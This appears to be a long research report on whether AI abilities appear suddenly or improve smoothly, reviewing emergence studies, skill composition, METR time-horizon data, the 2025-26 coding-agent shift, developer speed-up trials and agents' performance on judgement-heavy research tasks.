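Researchers have argued about sudden rises of this kind since 2022. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The paper plotted published scores for several families of models against the computing used to train them. On many tasks, scores stayed near the level of guessing over a wide range of training computing, then rose well above it. GPT-3 models could hardly add or subtract three-digit numbers until they reached 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better. Asking a model to write out its reasoning began to help at around 100 billion parameters.

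Wei and colleagues warned that strict scoring might hide gradual improvement. On six tasks where small models scored no better than chance, the probability these models gave to correct answers was already rising with model size. But the researchers doubted that scoring explained everything, because scores also jumped on classification tasks, which don't require a long answer to be exactly right.

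*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) developed the scoring explanation into a theory. If a model gets each digit of an answer right with probability p, it gets all L digits right with probability p^L, the same formula as for a chain of steps. For a five-digit answer, this chance rises from 3% to 59% as p goes from 0.5 to 0.9, while the average number of wrong digits falls linearly from 2.5 to 0.5.

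"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability depend on how answers are scored. GPT-3 models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. When only exact answers counted, the ability to get four- or five-digit answers right seemed to appear suddenly as the models got larger. When the same outputs were scored by the number of wrong digits, improvement was smooth. On a larger set of questions, even the small models were right more often than chance.

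Schaeffer and colleagues then examined BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had listed there appeared under two scoring rules. One accepts only an exact match, and the other gives credit only if the model rates the correct option as most likely. The researchers could also create such jumps themselves. Larger image networks reconstructed pictures steadily better, but when the researchers counted only pictures with an error below a chosen cut-off, the ability seemed to appear suddenly.

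Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that there was no evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". The paper is more cautious, accepting that digits are not really independent and that some abilities may be genuinely emergent. It also points out that having too few large models can make a curve look abrupt. Neighbouring models on these charts sometimes differed tenfold in training compute, so nobody could see what happened in between.

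### Jumps that survive a change of scoring

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that scores on four tasks, including translation between French and English, rose sharply even when answers got partial credit. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024) argues that partial credit can also mislead. If the sum is 10 + 11, the answers 22 and 11 get the same score because each has one wrong digit, though 22 is much closer to the correct answer, 21.

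*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct answer to Schaeffer. It compared more than 30 models, all trained on the same mixture of text, by their training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size. On eight of twelve tests, scores improved steadily as loss fell. On the other four, which were exams and maths word problems in English and Chinese, models of all sizes stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2. The threshold also appeared on the two exams when the paper tracked the probability of the correct answer, a continuous measure.

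After the threshold, though, scores rose gradually, so Du and colleagues found what this report calls a bend rather than a jump. Nobody looking only at the weaker models could have predicted where the bend would come, and the figure of 2.2 does not apply to models trained on other text.

A flat average can also hide changes that cancel out. In *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2024) separated easy questions from hard ones. As models grew, performance on hard questions got worse and then recovered, while performance on easy ones improved, dipped, and then improved steadily. The two patterns offset each other at first, and the overall score began to rise quickly when the easy questions started their steady improvement. Wu and Lo used the separate curves to predict when that rise would begin.

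### Luck in training

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested, but recent work has shifted to studying how results vary when the same model is trained many times. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They repeated this with hundreds of random seeds, which set each model's starting values and the order of its training data. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that could do the longer sums and one that mostly could not. The groups remained when they used a continuous score. As models grew, the share that succeeded rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success.

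Both sides of the earlier debate were therefore partly right. An individual model either has the skill or lacks it, but the chance of acquiring it changes smoothly with size. Companies can rarely afford to train their largest model many times, so one lucky run could make the skill seem to appear at a particular size. Models did need at least three layers to learn the longer sums.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied the internal workings of models as such skills appeared. One skill, continuing a repeated list of numbers, appeared abruptly, at a different time in each training run and on average earlier in larger models. At the same moment, the model acquired new attention patterns, which determine which earlier words it draws on. The task required both a pattern that picked out the previous word and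 one that copied from the earlier list. When the researchers inserted the new patterns into a version of the model saved just before the skill appeared, that version immediately gained most of the skill.

This is good evidence that a missing part can hold back a skill. But the largest model had only 410 million parameters, and each skill meant predicting a single word. A large model may learn huge numbers of such skills at different times, in which case its overall performance would still rise smoothly.

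### Combinations that appear late

Composition is easier to study in image generators, because researchers can control every property of the training pictures. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) used shapes that were circles or triangles, red or blue, and large or small. The training pictures included every property but no small blue triangles. By the fourth pass through the data, the model drew roughly the right shapes and sizes, but colour was the bottleneck, and most of its shapes stayed red until about the tenth pass. Around the fortieth, it suddenly began to draw small blue triangles. Multiplying the scores for shape, colour and size produced this sharp curve, while adding them produced a smooth one.

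They explain the result with a simple model. Suppose each basic skill has a chance p of being learned at every time step, independently of the others, and the model never forgets it. The chance of having all n skills by time t is:

(1 − (1−p)^t)^n

With p at 10%, this gives the following times:

| Skills needed | Steps to a 10% chance | Steps to a 50% chance | Steps to a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
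| 1 | 1 | 7 | 22 |
| 5 | 9 | 19 | 37 |
| 100 | 36 | 47 | 65 |

Combinations of more skills appear later but do not improve faster, since the climb from 10% to 90% success takes 20 to 30 steps in every row. The rise seems more sudden with many skills because it follows a long period with almost no success. The delay also grows slowly, so a combination of 100 skills takes only about two and a half times as long as one of five. Okawa and colleagues point out that the number of combined skills could therefore explode as a model keeps learning basic ones. Each new skill doubles the number of possible combinations, though only some would be useful.

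A model can also learn to combine skills before anyone sees it do so. *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024) found that image generators could already produce new combinations when researchers adjusted the models' internal values, while ordinary prompts still failed. If language models behave similarly, a better prompt or scaffold could suddenly reveal an ability the model had learned earlier.

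Lubana and colleagues studied a different cause of sudden improvement, a component that many tasks share. They trained models on an invented language, and performance on several narrow tasks began to rise together when the models learned the language's grammar and which properties go with which objects. They compare this to percolation, in which adding random links to a network joins its small clusters into one large cluster at a critical density. Their percolation model predicted how the point of sudden improvement would move when they changed the structure of the data.

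Other small models learned to combine skills more gradually. *Assign and Add* (Exoo, Bietti and Sous, 2026) trained models on arithmetic with named variables. The models learned to add, then to look up the variables, and finally refined their handling of some hard combinations they had never seen. They used the same internal mechanism for addition whether a number appeared directly or through a variable. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) examines grokking, in which a model suddenly generalises long after it has memorised its training data. It finds that models gradually apply a way of reasoning they already have to more facts, rather than suddenly acquiring a new one.

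### Combining is a skill too

Multiplication assumes that an agent with all the component skills can combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models on pairs of maths skills, with each skill taught separately. The models often scored above 69% on each skill, but the gains did not reliably carry over to problems that needed both.

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two groups of models working with data structures, which are ways of organising information in a program. One group practised single operations, such as one insertion, and the other practised sequences of operations. Practising sequences improved performance on both sequences and single operations, while practising single operations did little for sequences. The hardest tasks required models to merge results from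 separate branches of the work. On these tasks, all the models were nearly perfect at the single operations, but those that had practised only single operations soon fell to almost zero on the whole task as problems got larger.

He and colleagues prove that a model can perform each separate operation perfectly and still fail when it has to combine them, because combining them creates situations that the separate exercises never include. They found the same pattern in a small test that required a model to make several tool calls for one request. This makes it harder to forecast agents' abilities from tests of separate skills.

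Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can teach models to combine skills from scratch. Yuan, Chen and colleagues, in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, report that it can if the model already has the basic skills. A model that had learned to combine skills in one task could also do so in another, without practising combinations there, as long as it knew the second task's basic skills. By contrast, *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning helped models solve problems with three to five parts only if the models had already seen two-part examples. Without those examples it brought no improvement, even though the models had the separate skills.

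The results of Yuan and colleagues come closest to the idea of abilities suddenly starting to work together, since one general skill made many existing skills more useful at once. But practice on combinations can also improve performance gradually. In *Composition-RL* (2026), models practised on pairs of problems in which solving the second required the answer to the first. Accuracy on chains of three problems rose from 40% to 69% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 58% to 78% for a 30-billion-parameter one.

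Companies already train agents on whole tasks, so agents probably get better at combining skills while the skills improve. In that case, agents have few skills that they have mastered but can't yet combine. But nobody has run these controlled comparisons on the largest models.

### All-or-nothing scores for real jobs

A customer cannot use a payment system if one of its five essential parts fails, and somebody who wanted a blue triangle cannot use a red one. All-or-nothing scoring is right for such jobs because partial credit would hide what the customer cares about. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best score depends on what people want. The rise from 0.17 to 0.77 in the first example therefore has a real effect, since an employer who had to redo five jobs in six would now have to redo fewer than one in four. This could cross a usefulness threshold even though no single skill improved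 suddenly.

Someone who had measured the five skills and knew how they fail together could also predict the rise. Without those measurements, early progress is easy to miss. METR's January 2026 suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more. An agent with a 2% chance of success on each would have a 53% chance of failing all of them if it tried each once. A test of this size would usually show little or no sign of a rise from 0.1% to 2%, even though that is a twentyfold improvement.

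In other work, a partial result is still useful. An agent that finds eight of ten errors in a report saves someone time, and in many jobs a person can supply the part the agent missed. The value of agents therefore rises more smoothly than the share of jobs they finish alone.

METR's time horizon combines pass-or-fail results from many tasks that need different skills. A single task can therefore go from constant failure to constant success, as one did between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, while the horizon grows steadily. The horizon itself would jump only if many tasks were failing for lack of the same component.

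### Could one missing component hold everything back?

Long-term memory and learning on the job are plausible candidates for such a component. An agent that keeps nothing from earlier projects starts each one as a newcomer. Zhu and Cai distinguish several things called memory, including the current conversation, a record of past events, a saved task the agent can resume, and a learned skill. These are not interchangeable. For example, notes can record that a test failed, but they may not convey the judgement an engineer develops over a year of working with the same code.

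Substitutes may also work well for short projects but fail for long ones. In the earlier example, memory or notes supplied what was needed with probability 0.82. If a project depends on this ten separate times, the probability that they succeed every time is 0.14. With the other skills at 0.95, the chance of finishing the project is only 0.11. Raising memory from 0.1 to 0.9 would increase that chance to 0.67. Memory could therefore seem unimportant on today's tests and still limit much longer projects.

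METR's tasks are a poor test of learning on the job, because newcomers to a project can do them. Time horizons have grown to about a working week, which shows that agents can complete long tasks without such learning, but not that they could replace an experienced employee. If agents suddenly became able to learn on the job, the effect on employment might be much larger than the effect on METR's time horizons.

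There are reasons to doubt that a single component is limiting performance. Chen and colleagues conclude from their survey that success on long tasks depends on the whole system, including planning, memory, execution and training. If all five skills are at 0.7, making one of them perfect raises the chance of finishing only from 0.17 to 0.24. People have also been wrong about what was missing. GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance with a similar design and much more computing power.

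The first version of a new component is also unlikely to work fully. Suppose the other skills are at 0.95 and nothing can substitute for memory. If the first version raised memory from 0.1 to 0.3, the chance of finishing would rise from 0.08 to 0.24, and later versions would bring the remaining gains. Written reasoning is a partial precedent, since it lengthened METR's time horizons much less abruptly than it improved results on narrow tests.

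Learning on the job could have a more lasting effect than the others, because the agent would keep improving after its release. If many copies could share what they learned, each job would improve the agent for the next. Its abilities might then start to grow faster, even if the first version were barely better than the agents it replaced.

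## What evidence would show that abilities have combined, and whether any exists

If agents suddenly became much more capable, several abilities might have begun to work together, or there might be a more ordinary cause, such as a change in how they were tested. Which explanation is likelier depends partly on how often such leaps occur. Many programmers thought they saw one in the winter of 2025–26, when coding agents seemed to start working within a few weeks. That episode is the best case so far for trying out ways to tell these explanations apart.

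### How often technologies have jumped

Single advances worth more than ten years of earlier progress are rare. AI Impacts had verified about five when it set out its case on AI. Its later survey of historical trends listed ten events worth more than a century of progress, and 53 smaller or less certain ones. AI Impacts was looking for jumps, so these counts don't show how often they happen. The counts also leave out increases from zero, which are technically infinite but can be trivial, such as the first scooter of a new brand. The first agent to finish a month-long project would also be an increase from zero.

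AI Impacts considers the base rate of large jumps extremely low and has found no convincing reason to treat AI as an exception, though it regards the question as open. It rejects one argument for a jump that resembles the idea of abilities suddenly combining. According to that argument, a system can replace a person only once it has a minimum level of every skill the job requires, and by then it will be far better than people at some of them. Performance on those skills might therefore leap when the system takes over. AI Impacts answers that a new technology seldom has to replace a person all at once. It can work alongside someone who supplies the skills it lacks, so people can use its strengths early. Programmers used coding models this way long before any model could finish a project alone.

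Copying, another proposed cause of a jump, could magnify one that has some other cause, but it is hard to see how it could start one. A company could run thousands of copies of its first very capable agent at once, but the same computers would already have been running copies of a slightly worse one. AI Impacts is also unpersuaded that a jump would come from discovering one simple idea on which intelligence depends, because people have discovered many simple ideas before and jumps have still been rare.

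Sudden combination has a low base rate, so a claim that it has happened needs several pieces of evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance that abilities have combined is 5% before any evidence. A result that is four times as likely if they have combined raises the chance to about 17%. A second, independent result of the same strength raises it to 46%, and a third to 77%. If all three results had a single cause, such as extra training on code, together they would be only slightly stronger evidence than one.

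### Yudkowsky and Christiano on sudden generality

The best-known dispute on this question is between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, who argued about it at length in public in late 2021. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, from which METR later split off.

Yudkowsky starts by comparing humans with chimpanzees. A human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's and built on much the same plan, yet only humans design rockets, an ability evolution never selected for. He infers that some general ability, once it was good enough, gave humans many other skills, and that AI could cross a similar threshold quickly. He accepts that some measures, such as how well a model predicts text, improve smoothly, but he doubts that anyone can tell from them when a particular ability will arrive.

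Christiano gives the same answer as AI Impacts, that evolution was not selecting for technology. If it had been, chimpanzees would have been much better at technology, and the step to humans would have been smaller. Companies, by contrast, are always trying to make AI useful, so they should find and sell a weaker version of any valuable ability first. He expects jumps mostly in areas where few people have been trying to make progress. In a 2018 essay he predicted that the world economy would double over a four-year period before it first doubled within a single year, which would still be extraordinarily fast. He and Yudkowsky disagree more about how much warning there will be than about how fast progress will eventually become.

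AI Impacts also questions the comparison, because humans may owe much of their success to language and shared discoveries rather than to superior individual brains. If so, the gap between the species is poor evidence of what a small improvement in one mind can do.

The two men struggled to find near-term events on which their predictions differed. One was whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Yudkowsky put the chance at more than 16%, and Christiano at 8%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-level scores in July 2025. By the same arithmetic as above, this favours Yudkowsky's view by a factor of about two. However, the result is evidence about how fast models improved at maths, and we can infer little from it about whether separate abilities combined.

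The history of coding agents so far looks more like Christiano's picture. Companies sold weak assistants, then unreliable agents, then better ones. Yudkowsky could fairly reply that AI has not yet crossed the threshold he has in mind.

### Six tests

The table lists six tests that could help distinguish a combination of abilities from ordinary improvement.

| Test | Evidence for combination | Evidence against |
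|---|---|---|
| Unrelated long tasks | Tests in several fields rise above trend within the same few months | Only one field rises, or the fields rise at different times |
| Partial credit | The share of each project's milestones that agents reach also leaps | Agents had been reaching steadily more milestones before they finished any projects |
| Prediction from components | Agents finish far more projects than their scores on separate skills predict | The formula that fitted older agents also fits the new ones |
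| Removal of a component | Removing it costs the new agent a much larger share of its successes than it cost the old one | Both agents lose the same share |
| Untrained fields | Gains appear in work for which the company did not train the model | Gains stay within the fields it trained for |
| Steepness | Success falls off more slowly as tasks get longer | The whole curve moves to longer tasks and keeps its slope |

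Removing a component from a new agent can show that the agent needs it, but not that its abilities have combined. An agent that cannot open files, for example, will fail almost every task. The removal test must therefore also remove the same component from an old agent and compare the effects. Suppose an old agent succeeds 10% of the time without the ability to run its own tests and 15% of the time with it, while a new agent without this ability succeeds 12% of the time. If the two improvements simply multiply, the new agent with the ability should succeed 18% of the time. A result of 60% would show that the new model and the ability to test its work raise the success rate far more together than their separate effects predict.

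A smooth partial-credit score is good evidence that an agent was making progress all along, but it doesn't rule out a missing ability. An agent might write every part of a program correctly for years without getting the parts to run together. Its milestone score would be high and smooth, and finished programs would appear suddenly once it acquired the last ability. The partial-credit test therefore works best together with removal.

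Several of these tests also depend on the scale used to measure ability. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that benchmark scores can rank models but cannot measure the distance between them, since a small gain in score may reflect a large gain in real ability, or the reverse. On this view, the size of a jump depends on the measure chosen. But if a single release made it possible to complete many kinds of project that every earlier agent had failed, the change would be visible on any reasonable scale.

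### What can look like a combination

A new task suite can change the trend even when the agents stay the same. METR's January 2026 suite, for example, lowered GPT-4's estimated time horizon and raised GPT-5's. It helps to check which conclusions still hold after such a change. The doubling time over the whole period was still 196 days when METR combined the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with the new ones for later models.

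Better scaffolds are another candidate. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are coding agents with much longer instructions than METR's own scaffolds, and each company has tuned its agent to its own models. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared them with simpler or more general scaffolds. Claude Opus 4.5 ran in Claude Code and in a plain ReAct loop, while GPT-5 ran in Codex and in Triframe, which has copies of the model propose several actions and rate them before each step. When METR resampled the results, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so neither product had a clear advantage. However, the tasks ran without a person, and people mostly use these products interactively, so the scaffolds may help more when a programmer is there to answer questions.

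A company can also make a model look better by spending more on each run. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with a METR researcher, discusses this possibility. In the scaffold comparison, METR raised the token limit for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million and the time horizon barely changed, so more spending probably would not have produced a large increase for that model.

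Falling prices can produce a sudden rise in use without any new ability. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) reports that the cheapest run to solve at least 60% of Aider, a set of coding exercises, cost $186.50 in December 2024 and $4.80 by August 2025.

Selective release is harder to detect from outside. If a company builds four models and releases only the last, the public sees one large step where its staff saw four small ones. More frequent releases can instead make progress look faster than it is. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) guarded against this by drawing a line between successive record-holders and taking a value from it for each day, so a month with five releases counted no more than a month with one.

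### The winter when coding agents began to work

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, within about a week of new models from OpenAI and Google. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI tools, wrote about it the same day in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* (Willison, 2025). He called the price "a big relief" because it was much lower than the previous Opus's. By 4 January, Willison (2026) thought that Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 marked an inflection point. In his view, models had become a little better in a way that "tips across an invisible capability line", and many harder coding problems had suddenly become solvable.

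Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead AI at Tesla, changed his mind more sharply. He was sceptical about agents in October, but three months later he said they had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" in December (The Decoder, *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English*). In a passage that Willison (2026) quoted on 26 February, Karpathy wrote, with some qualifications, that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since".

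Others noticed the same change. LeadDev, a site for software managers, quotes the newsletter writer Gergely Orosz calling the November and December releases "the tipping point". *An AI Odyssey, Part 4* describes two improvements, one in the summer of 2025 and one in December and January. It estimates that agents helped with 20% of the author's coding effort in August and about 60% afterwards.

These are dated accounts by people who use agents for their own work, so they deserve some weight, but they are not independent. *November Inflection* (2026), an entry on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, repeats Willison's sentence about the invisible line. People who noticed no change also had less reason to write about it. The investment firm Sequoia Capital, which has an interest in the matter, wrote that coding agents had crossed "a capability threshold" within weeks. But in the same essay,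 Sequoia guesses that agents could probably work reliably for only about 30 minutes, and it bases its forecasts on a smooth exponential.

Most of these accounts are about usefulness. Willison himself describes small improvements that made a large practical difference, and his collection of posts on the period, *15 posts tagged “november-2025-inflection”*, also describes the agents as more useful.

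### Did use change as suddenly?

Use of coding agents grew fast. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Claude Code was earning more than $2.5 billion a year by early February 2026, nine months after its release. They thought real-world use might have shifted even more than measured ability had improved. Yet they note that Anthropic's total revenue kept growing about tenfold a year, as it had before. If agents had suddenly become far more valuable that winter, revenue would probably have risen above that trend, unless a shortage of computing power or long contracts delayed the increase.

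Contributions of public code have risen sharply, but the data don't show precisely when. According to Malo and colleagues, programmers sent code to GitHub, the main site for sharing it, 80% more often in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, compared with a usual yearly increase of 15%. In September 2026 they counted 16.46 million public contributions that credited an AI tool, 19.8 times as many as a year before. Claude Code accounted for 87% of these. Crediting the tool is optional, so part of that increase could come from programmers crediting it more often.

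Malo and colleagues also counted new packages, code that programmers publish for others to reuse. Growth in new Python packages rose from 1% a year to 23% after February 2025, and in new Rust packages from 19% to 123%. They then tested each month from August 2024 to August 2025 as the date of the break. August 2025, the last month tested, fitted best for two of the four collections. A later break might fit those two even better, so the analysis neither supports nor excludes a change that winter.

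### How much faster developers worked

METR's randomised studies of software developers come closest to measuring the change directly. The first, which ran from February to June 2025, found that experienced developers took 19% longer with AI (interval 2% to 39%). The second, described in METR (2026), began in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first study. All the developers listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task.

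| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% interval | Equivalent speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 returning developers | –18% | –38% to +9% | 1.22 times |
| 47 new developers | –4% | –15% to +9% | 1.04 times |

Both intervals include zero gain. METR still believes the true speed-up was probably larger, because developers held back the tasks AI would have helped with most. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. Others refused to take part, though METR's cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have put some people off.

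Suppose, for example, that a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and a tenth that takes two hours with AI and twenty without. All ten take 38 hours without AI and 20 with it, so AI makes the developer 1.9 times as fast. If the developer leaves the tenth task out of the study, the results will show no speed-up. METR also had trouble measuring time when developers worked on something else while an agent was running.

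In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concludes that recent models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial has become unreliable. The trial also cannot establish when any improvement happened, because it began in August and mixes work from before and after the winter releases. Results from the returning developers suggest an improvement since early 2025, but it could have been gradual.

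Surveys give larger figures. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers in early 2026 how much AI multiplied the value of their work. The median answer was 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and the median forecast for March 2027 was 2.5 times. When METR asked about speed, the median was 3 times. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew that developers in its first study had overestimated the benefit by 40 percentage points. Seven people gave at least two answers of tenfold or more. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and judged that both had overstated the gain.

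### A jump, a bend or a usefulness threshold?

Malo and colleagues fitted a trend to the time horizons of the leading models of 2023 and 2024 and compared it with those of eight later models. All eight were above the trend, and the median was 3.6 times the prediction. At one doubling every seven months, that is about 13 months of progress. But they divided the models at February 2025, when Anthropic previewed Claude Code, so the test detects the bend already visible on METR's chart. The earlier period also includes the apparent pause of 2023, which lowers the predictions. The eight results aren't independent evidence, because the models all lie on the same steeper line.

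The same method gives a rough check on the winter's models. A line through Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5, extended from August 2025, predicts horizons of about 8 hours for Opus 4.5 and nearly 15 for Opus 4.6. The measured horizons were about 5 and 12 hours. Compared with METR's slower trend of 131 days per doubling, Opus 4.5 was slightly behind and Opus 4.6 slightly ahead. Two models make a crude test, and the interval for Opus 4.6 is very wide, but these results don't suggest a jump or a new change in the growth rate. Malo and colleagues also extended the trend since 2023 and expected horizons to reach a working week around December 2026. METR reported a horizon of about that length in November.

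A usefulness threshold fits the evidence better. Suppose a job takes a programmer an hour by hand. Delegating it to an agent takes half an hour of instructions and checking, and if the agent fails, the programmer still has to do the hour's work. If the agent succeeds with probability p, delegating takes an average of 30 + 60(1 − p) minutes, so it saves time only when p is above 50%. If p rises from 45% to 55%, delegating goes from losing three minutes per job to saving three. A sensible programmer would then switch from delegating none of these jobs to delegating all of them, even though this saves only 5% of the time they take by hand. At 70% the job takes 48 minutes, and at 90% it takes 36.

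This would explain how programmers could change their habits within weeks while time horizons stayed on trend and the measured gains in speed were modest. The lower price of Opus 4.5 would also have encouraged the change. Because jobs differ in how long they take to check, the change would be spread over months and programmers would disagree about when it happened, as they do. Some name November, some name December, and *An AI Odyssey* gives two separate dates. The explanation is still an inference, because nobody measured these programmers' success rates before and after the releases.

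### What the other tests show

Epoch AI's report comes closest to a test across unrelated tasks. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures, repeatedly hiding the later data and checking how well each curve predicted the next six months. Progress had sped up on three measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon and an index of maths tests. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others, described these three best. In that description, reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast, which would mean a sudden jump as well as faster progress. However, several other accelerating curves did almost as well, so it is uncertain whether there was a separate jump. The change dates from 2024, and none of the eight curves allowed for a second break in late 2025.

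The fourth measure, from WeirdML, showed no acceleration, though Epoch AI had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. WeirdML is a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies have not trained for this kind of work. *WeirdML Time Horizons* estimates how long the same problems would take a person and finds a doubling time of 5.7 months on one calibration, compared with 4.3 months on METR's suite since 2023. So the evidence on untrained fields points more towards better training on code and maths than towards a general combination of abilities.

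The rate of new discoveries is another way to look for gains in different fields. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) collected public records up to August 2026. People and models were finding security flaws in software much faster, and new mathematical results somewhat faster. Improvements to algorithms and other optimisations had not sped up dramatically. Programs can usually score an optimisation automatically, so the lack of a quick score can't easily explain the slower gains there. METR warns that companies may be keeping discoveries to themselves.

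The steepness test misleadingly suggests that abilities have combined. On METR's fitted curves, the slope is about 1.0 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.6 for Opus 4.6, so success falls more slowly with task length for the newer model. But most of the difference comes from Opus 4.6's failures on very easy tasks, which flattened its curve. Without them, its slope would be about 0.9. The slope for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is also doubtful, because of the cluster of failures that *How to game the METR plot* pointed out.

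In some runs from the same winter, an agent still failed to combine planning with repair. In METR's scaffold comparison, Opus 4.5 once made a four-step plan in Claude Code and realised only at the last step that its solution was poor. It submitted the solution anyway instead of trying another approach. In several runs of another task, it used most of its limited queries on an automated script that never printed the results. A few bad runs are weak evidence about average performance, but they give reason to doubt that the agent had acquired a general ability to manage long projects.

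Epoch AI and Malo and colleagues tracked overall results, and METR swapped whole scaffolds. None of these studies gave the agents partial credit for unfinished projects, predicted their success from separate skills, or removed the same component from an old agent and a new one. To do all three in one experiment, researchers could run the leading models from before and after November 2025 on the same long projects with equal budgets, record the milestones each one reached, and repeat the runs without memory or without the ability to test code. They would also need to score each skill separately, ideally in situations that arise within the projects, because isolated exercises can miss the difficulty of combining skills.

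## How agents perform on real work and on tasks that need judgement

The newsletter Understanding AI observed in April 2026 that METR's tasks are well-defined, self-contained and easy to verify. Much paid work is none of these things. A company that chooses a research direction may wait a year to learn whether it chose well, and even then people may disagree. If agents improve much faster at tasks that are easy to verify than at this kind of work, METR's time horizon is a poor guide to when they will cross a threshold outside its tests.

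METR (2026) found in June that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, given 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, solved some that no public model METR had tested had solved. But on a more open-ended research task, the model chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR thought the model was a roughly on-trend advance and probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

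Progress seems to carry over from one kind of checkable task to another. METR earlier compared nine benchmarks, in fields from scientific reasoning to robotics and self-driving, and found rates of improvement broadly similar to the long-run doubling time of seven months. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report fast progress at Slay the Spire, a strategy video game. In half a year, the best models went from hardly being able to beat it to winning over 90% of runs at basic difficulty. The game requires planning, but each run ends in a clear win or loss. Epoch AI warns that the 2024 speed-up may not extend to tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

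### METR's judgement tasks

The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that require judgement and matter for automating AI research. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs and, according to Newsroom America, considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Meanwhile, time horizons on METR's checkable tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months.

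Designing an evaluation tests other skills as well as judgement. The designer needs a worthwhile question, tasks of the right difficulty and a scoring method that agents cannot easily cheat, and one bad choice can make the whole design useless. Grading an argument tests judgement more directly, because the model has nothing to build or run. But philosophers often disagree about which arguments are good, so a low score may partly reflect a difference of opinion.

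A score of zero is also weak evidence about the trend. A model with a one-in-five chance of producing a useful design would fail on all of its first ten designs about 11% of the time. A single round of scores cannot show whether judgement is improving slowly or improving quickly from a low level. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who welcomed the new tasks, said he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended work.

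### What OpenAI's researchers hand to agents

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, tracks the work its researchers give to coding agents. The success rates in the first two rows of this table come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The last two rows show the results of applying METR's formula to those rates, treating the bands as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, their midpoints on a logarithmic scale.

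| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Finished unaided, tasks of 2 to 4 human hours | 23% | 46% |
| Finished unaided, tasks of 4 to 8 human hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 h 13 min |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On these figures, the 50% horizon for real research tasks doubled about every five months, which is slower than METR's 3.6 months but still fast. The 80% horizon hardly changed. However, a curve through two points gives only a rough estimate, and the 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data.

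Success varied widely with the kind of work. OpenAI estimated that from August to mid-October, agents succeeded unaided 79% of the time when they monitored training runs for problems, and 25% of the time when they wrote code for running finished models and serving them to users. Agents did badly at serving code even though anyone can run it and measure its speed, so the results don't fit a simple division between checkable work and work that needs judgement. The serving tasks may have been longer, or may have required knowledge of a large private codebase that no newcomer has.

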